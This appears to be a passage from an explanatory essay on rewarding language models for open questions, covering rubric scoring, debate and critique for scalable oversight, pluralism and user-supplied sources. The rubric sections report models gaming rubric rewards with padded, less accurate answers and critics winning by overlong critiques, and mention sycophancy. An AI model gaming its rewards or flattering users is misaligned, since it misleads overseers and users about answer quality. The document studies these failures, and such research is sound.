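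Instructing a model to be neutral carries a similar risk. The added ambivalence that made models look fairer to Westwood's participants would improve many answers about coal but weaken an answer about the cause of warming. Models also tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a set of arguments, according to *PERSPECTRA* (2026).

A better test would ask the same model both settled and open questions, before and after feedback training, and count how often it hedges on the settled ones and takes one side on the open ones. A model would fail if it always gave two sides, even on a settled question such as warming, or always chose one, even on an open question such as coal.

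## Training signals for questions without an answer key

Developers can use an answer key to train a model on the cause of global warming, but they need another source of reward for a question such as whether a poor country should limit its use of coal. They can replace the key with a list of criteria, help the judge with critiques or debates, or reward the model for representing several viewpoints. Users can also avoid part of the problem by supplying the facts themselves.

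### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric works like a teacher's marking scheme. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The model writing the rubric could see a reference answer, and it labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

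reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the pitfall. A rubric with a single criterion, "gives the correct answer", is an ordinary answer key. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

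An overall judgement is vague, so length and style can affect the score. Rubrics address this problem. The table gives the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians. The judge gave a single mark in each case.

| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
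| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

A reference answer or a rubric alone produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. Some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy rubrics, because HealthBench also uses them and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the main tests. But rubric training also improved accuracy by up to 7 per cent, relative to training on marks alone, on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes an experiment in which using answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than either reward alone.

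### A rubric for the causes of the First World War

A developer might write this rubric for "What caused the First World War?", using the weights from Gunjal's team. The last two columns show how two invented answers would do.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers German support for Austria-Hungary in July 1914 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the alliance system | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
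| Covers mobilisation plans | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Covers nationalism in the Balkans | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that historians disagree | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a historian | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids factual errors | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.83** | **0.81** |

Answer A gives each cause one sentence, adds that historians such as Fritz Fischer disagree, and wrongly says that Russia mobilised only after Germany had declared war on it. Much of the argument about blame depends on the order of those events, but answer A would still get a perfect score if the judge missed the error. Answer B explains carefully how German support, the alliances and the mobilisation plans affected one another, and what historians dispute about them. It scores lower because it leaves out the Balkans and names no historians.

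The weights also favour one school of historians. German policy counts as essential in this rubric and Balkan nationalism only as important, but a historian who puts more blame on Serbia might reverse those weights. Training on the rubric would push every answer towards its author's view.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a rubric hackable if an answer can easily get a top score by adding items, headings or citations without improving. In its example of badly chosen weights, a memo on whether to freeze a software project earns five points for the correct filename and only one for its recommendation.

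### Higher scores for worse answers

Models trained on rubrics learn to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check which criteria the answers met. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge for the medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent later. Typically, the judge had accepted part of a requirement, a claim the answer only implied, or a passage that was only roughly on topic. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

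A better judge did not solve the second problem. With the rubric, the three strong models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of the medical questions, but without it they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Such criteria made up 90.2 per cent of the weight in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues examined, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not retrain with a different balance.

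*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested another explanation, that adding up points lets easy criteria compensate for a missed essential one. After rubric training, a small model's score on detailed medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

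To address this, the researchers group related criteria and award their combined weight only if an answer meets all of them. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but the score was still below the untrained model's 54.1. A model scored the answers against both sets of criteria, so the figures do not show what physicians would have thought of the answers.

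Grouping needs care on the war question too. Suppose the first group covers German support, mobilisation and factual accuracy, the second covers the alliances and the Balkans, and the third contains the two criteria about historians. Answer A then scores 0.51 and answer B 0.49, because B loses the whole third group for not naming a historian. If the developer drops that requirement, B leads 0.66 to 0.48. Without grouping, B would lead only 0.86 to 0.82 after the same change.

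The damage varied by subject. Two judge models that did not see a rubric both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, but they disagreed in science. An essay on the causes of a war has something in common with both medicine and writing, so we can't predict from these results whether training would make such essays better or worse.

Rubrics can also reward certainty that the evidence does not support. In an example from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an answer that gave a probability of 0.0 per cent scored 64 points higher than one that acknowledged the evidence did not settle the question.

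Law examiners face the same difficulty, because a student can often defend more than one decision in a case. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) argues that crediting only the result penalises defensible alternatives and rewards guessing. It recommends crediting the reasoning, giving each foreseeable alternative its own path through the rubric, and sending unexpected answers to the examiner.

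For the war, this would mean replacing some of the topics with a criterion such as "supports its conclusion with evidence and answers the strongest objection". Answer B would do much better than answer A on that criterion. But applying it takes more judgement than checking whether an answer mentions the Balkans, so style could again influence the score.

### Critiques and debates

A judge who cannot check an answer alone may do better with help finding its faults. In the simplest arrangement, a second model writes a critique and the judge reads it alongside the answer. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers over several rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this purpose in 2018, assuming that telling the truth is easier than lying when an opponent can reply.

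*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions from QuALITY, the reading set that Wen's team also used. Unlike the judges, the debaters could see the story. A tool marked the quotations that matched the text, and the judges were told to trust only those. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The model argued for the correct answer half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

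| Help for the judge | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by selecting the arguments that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. Ordinary feedback training is more like consultancy, since one model tries to satisfy a judge and no opponent replies. Optimising for persuasion can make judges more accurate if there is a capable opponent and the judge can verify some of the evidence. The researchers accept that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

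Much of the benefit came from this unequal access to information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser defends the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters had the source text, debate beat a judge answering alone, but it did not beat a judge who was given the text. On tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

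More recent work explains some of these mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a coding or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

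Most of these experiments tested debate without using it for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there for much longer. Training on the answer key reached 77.3 per cent accuracy.

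The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room for a careful argument, which would be a bigger problem in history than in school mathematics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debates on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per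 cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

People still chose the wrong side more than 40 per cent of the time, so truth has only a limited advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. The study used conversations with one model, not debates, but its results suggest that judges who know little rely heavily on the opponent to expose false claims.

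A developer can also train a judge to write better critiques. Wang and colleagues add a bonus when a reward model's critique makes the same main points as a human one, to discourage right choices made for bad reasons. This improved two small reward models more than rewarding the choice alone. On contested questions, though, the bonus can teach the model one annotator's opinion. In their example about the French Revolution, a model would earn the bonus by calling an interpretation of Louis XVI's role a historical inaccuracy.

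### Debate when both sides are defensible

In all of these debate experiments, one side was right. Suppose instead that two models debate whether Germany bore most of the blame for the First World War, and that a fair judge would find both cases equally strong. Each model should win half the time. If one wins more often, the cause must be something other than the strength of its case, such as its style or the judge's sympathies, and rewards of r and 1 − r would train both models to exploit it. An earlier experiment found that judges could also favour whoever spoke second, so Carro and colleagues made their debaters argue simultaneously.

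Debate can still help with such a question, because an opponent can expose an invented telegram or a reversed order of mobilisation and bring up evidence the first speaker left out. The transcript then contains a case for each side that has survived an attack, which is useful for writing a balanced answer. But the verdict shows only which side argued better in front of that judge, so a developer who uses it as the reward trains the model to take a side.

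Debate might work better if the models argued about the quality of an answer rather than the causes of the war. One model would write an account of the causes, and a critic would argue that it contains errors, leaves out a major position or states a disputed judgement as fact. The judge would reward the account for withstanding these objections, and a fair account of both schools could win against any critic. The judge would still have to decide which omissions matter. Neither Elasky's team nor Kenton's has tested this, since both used problems with verifiable answers.

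### Rewarding several viewpoints

Sorensen and colleagues describe steerability, alongside Overton and distributional pluralism, as an aim for models that serve people who disagree. A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a historian who blames Germany. Training for each of these three aims requires a separate reward.

To train for Overton pluralism, in which an answer covers the range of reasonable positions, a developer could use a rubric with one criterion for each major position, or ask people from each camp whether the answer represents them, as Poole-Dayan's team did. Both methods correct the loss of minority views caused by giving each answer a single preference score. They depend on a list of reasonable positions, and a list that includes unreasonable ones produces false balance.

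The judge for a steerable model needs to know which perspective the user requested, and rewards answers that represent it accurately. This removes some of the hidden context that Siththaranjan's team described, because ratings from people who want different things are no longer combined into one score. The danger is sycophancy, because a model that treats a question from someone who blames Germany as a request for the case against Germany will tell that user what they already believe.

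For distributional pluralism, which matches the spread of views in a population, a developer can train on individual people's answers instead of on what most of them prefer. If 60 per cent of people choose answer A, and p is the probability the model gives it, the average loss from ordinary next-token training is:

loss = −0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This loss is smallest when p is 0.6. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, preference training raised answer A's share to 0.98, and at that value of p the loss is more than twice as high. Training a model to imitate a varied set of people therefore penalises it for dropping the minority's answer, whereas training it to maximise a preference score can reward it for doing so.

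Zhang and Yu's team asked a model for several answers with a probability for each. This recovers variety without further training, but the stated probabilities may not match any survey's results.

Matching a population's answers is useful for simulating a survey but a poor aim for an assistant talking to one student. If 30 per cent of the population believed a falsehood, a perfectly matched model would repeat it in 30 per cent of its answers on the subject.

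### Facts supplied by the user

The Oxford researchers' remedy in 2023 was to change how people use models. In what they call zero-shot translation, the user supplies vetted information and asks the model only to change its form, for example from bullet points into prose or from data into code for a graph. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model specifically for that source and format. The user then checks the result against the source, which is much easier than checking an answer against everything known about a subject.

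Mittelstadt and colleagues got ChatGPT to summarise the GDPR correctly by giving it source material along with the request. This method addresses errors that come from gaps or common mistakes in the training text, and it does not require changing the model's rewards. They claim that it "can ensure LLMs tell the truth", but they also say that it is not a complete solution, because false information can still enter the output. For example, a model asked to write code with an obscure software library may call functions that do not exist unless the user supplies the library's documentation.

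Peters and Chin-Yee effectively tested this method by giving models the scientific texts to summarise, and the models still often overgeneralised. A user could catch these errors by comparing each summary with its source, but many people ask for a summary to avoid reading the source.

The method also assumes that somebody can vet the facts. The regulator's guidance in the GDPR example has official standing, but no such authority exists for the causes of the First World War. A student who supplies a chapter by Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany was mainly responsible, will get a different summary from one who supplies a chapter of Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers*, which spreads responsibility more widely. Both summaries could be accurate, but either would meet the Oxford researchers' own description of careless speech if it presented one school's view as the answer.

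She could supply both chapters and ask the model to say which historian makes each claim. Somebody would still have to choose the historians, and a beginner may not know whom she has left out. But a judge with the two chapters can check whether Fischer said Germany was mainly to blame, even though no answer key can settle whether it was, and a developer could reward a model for attributing the claim correctly.
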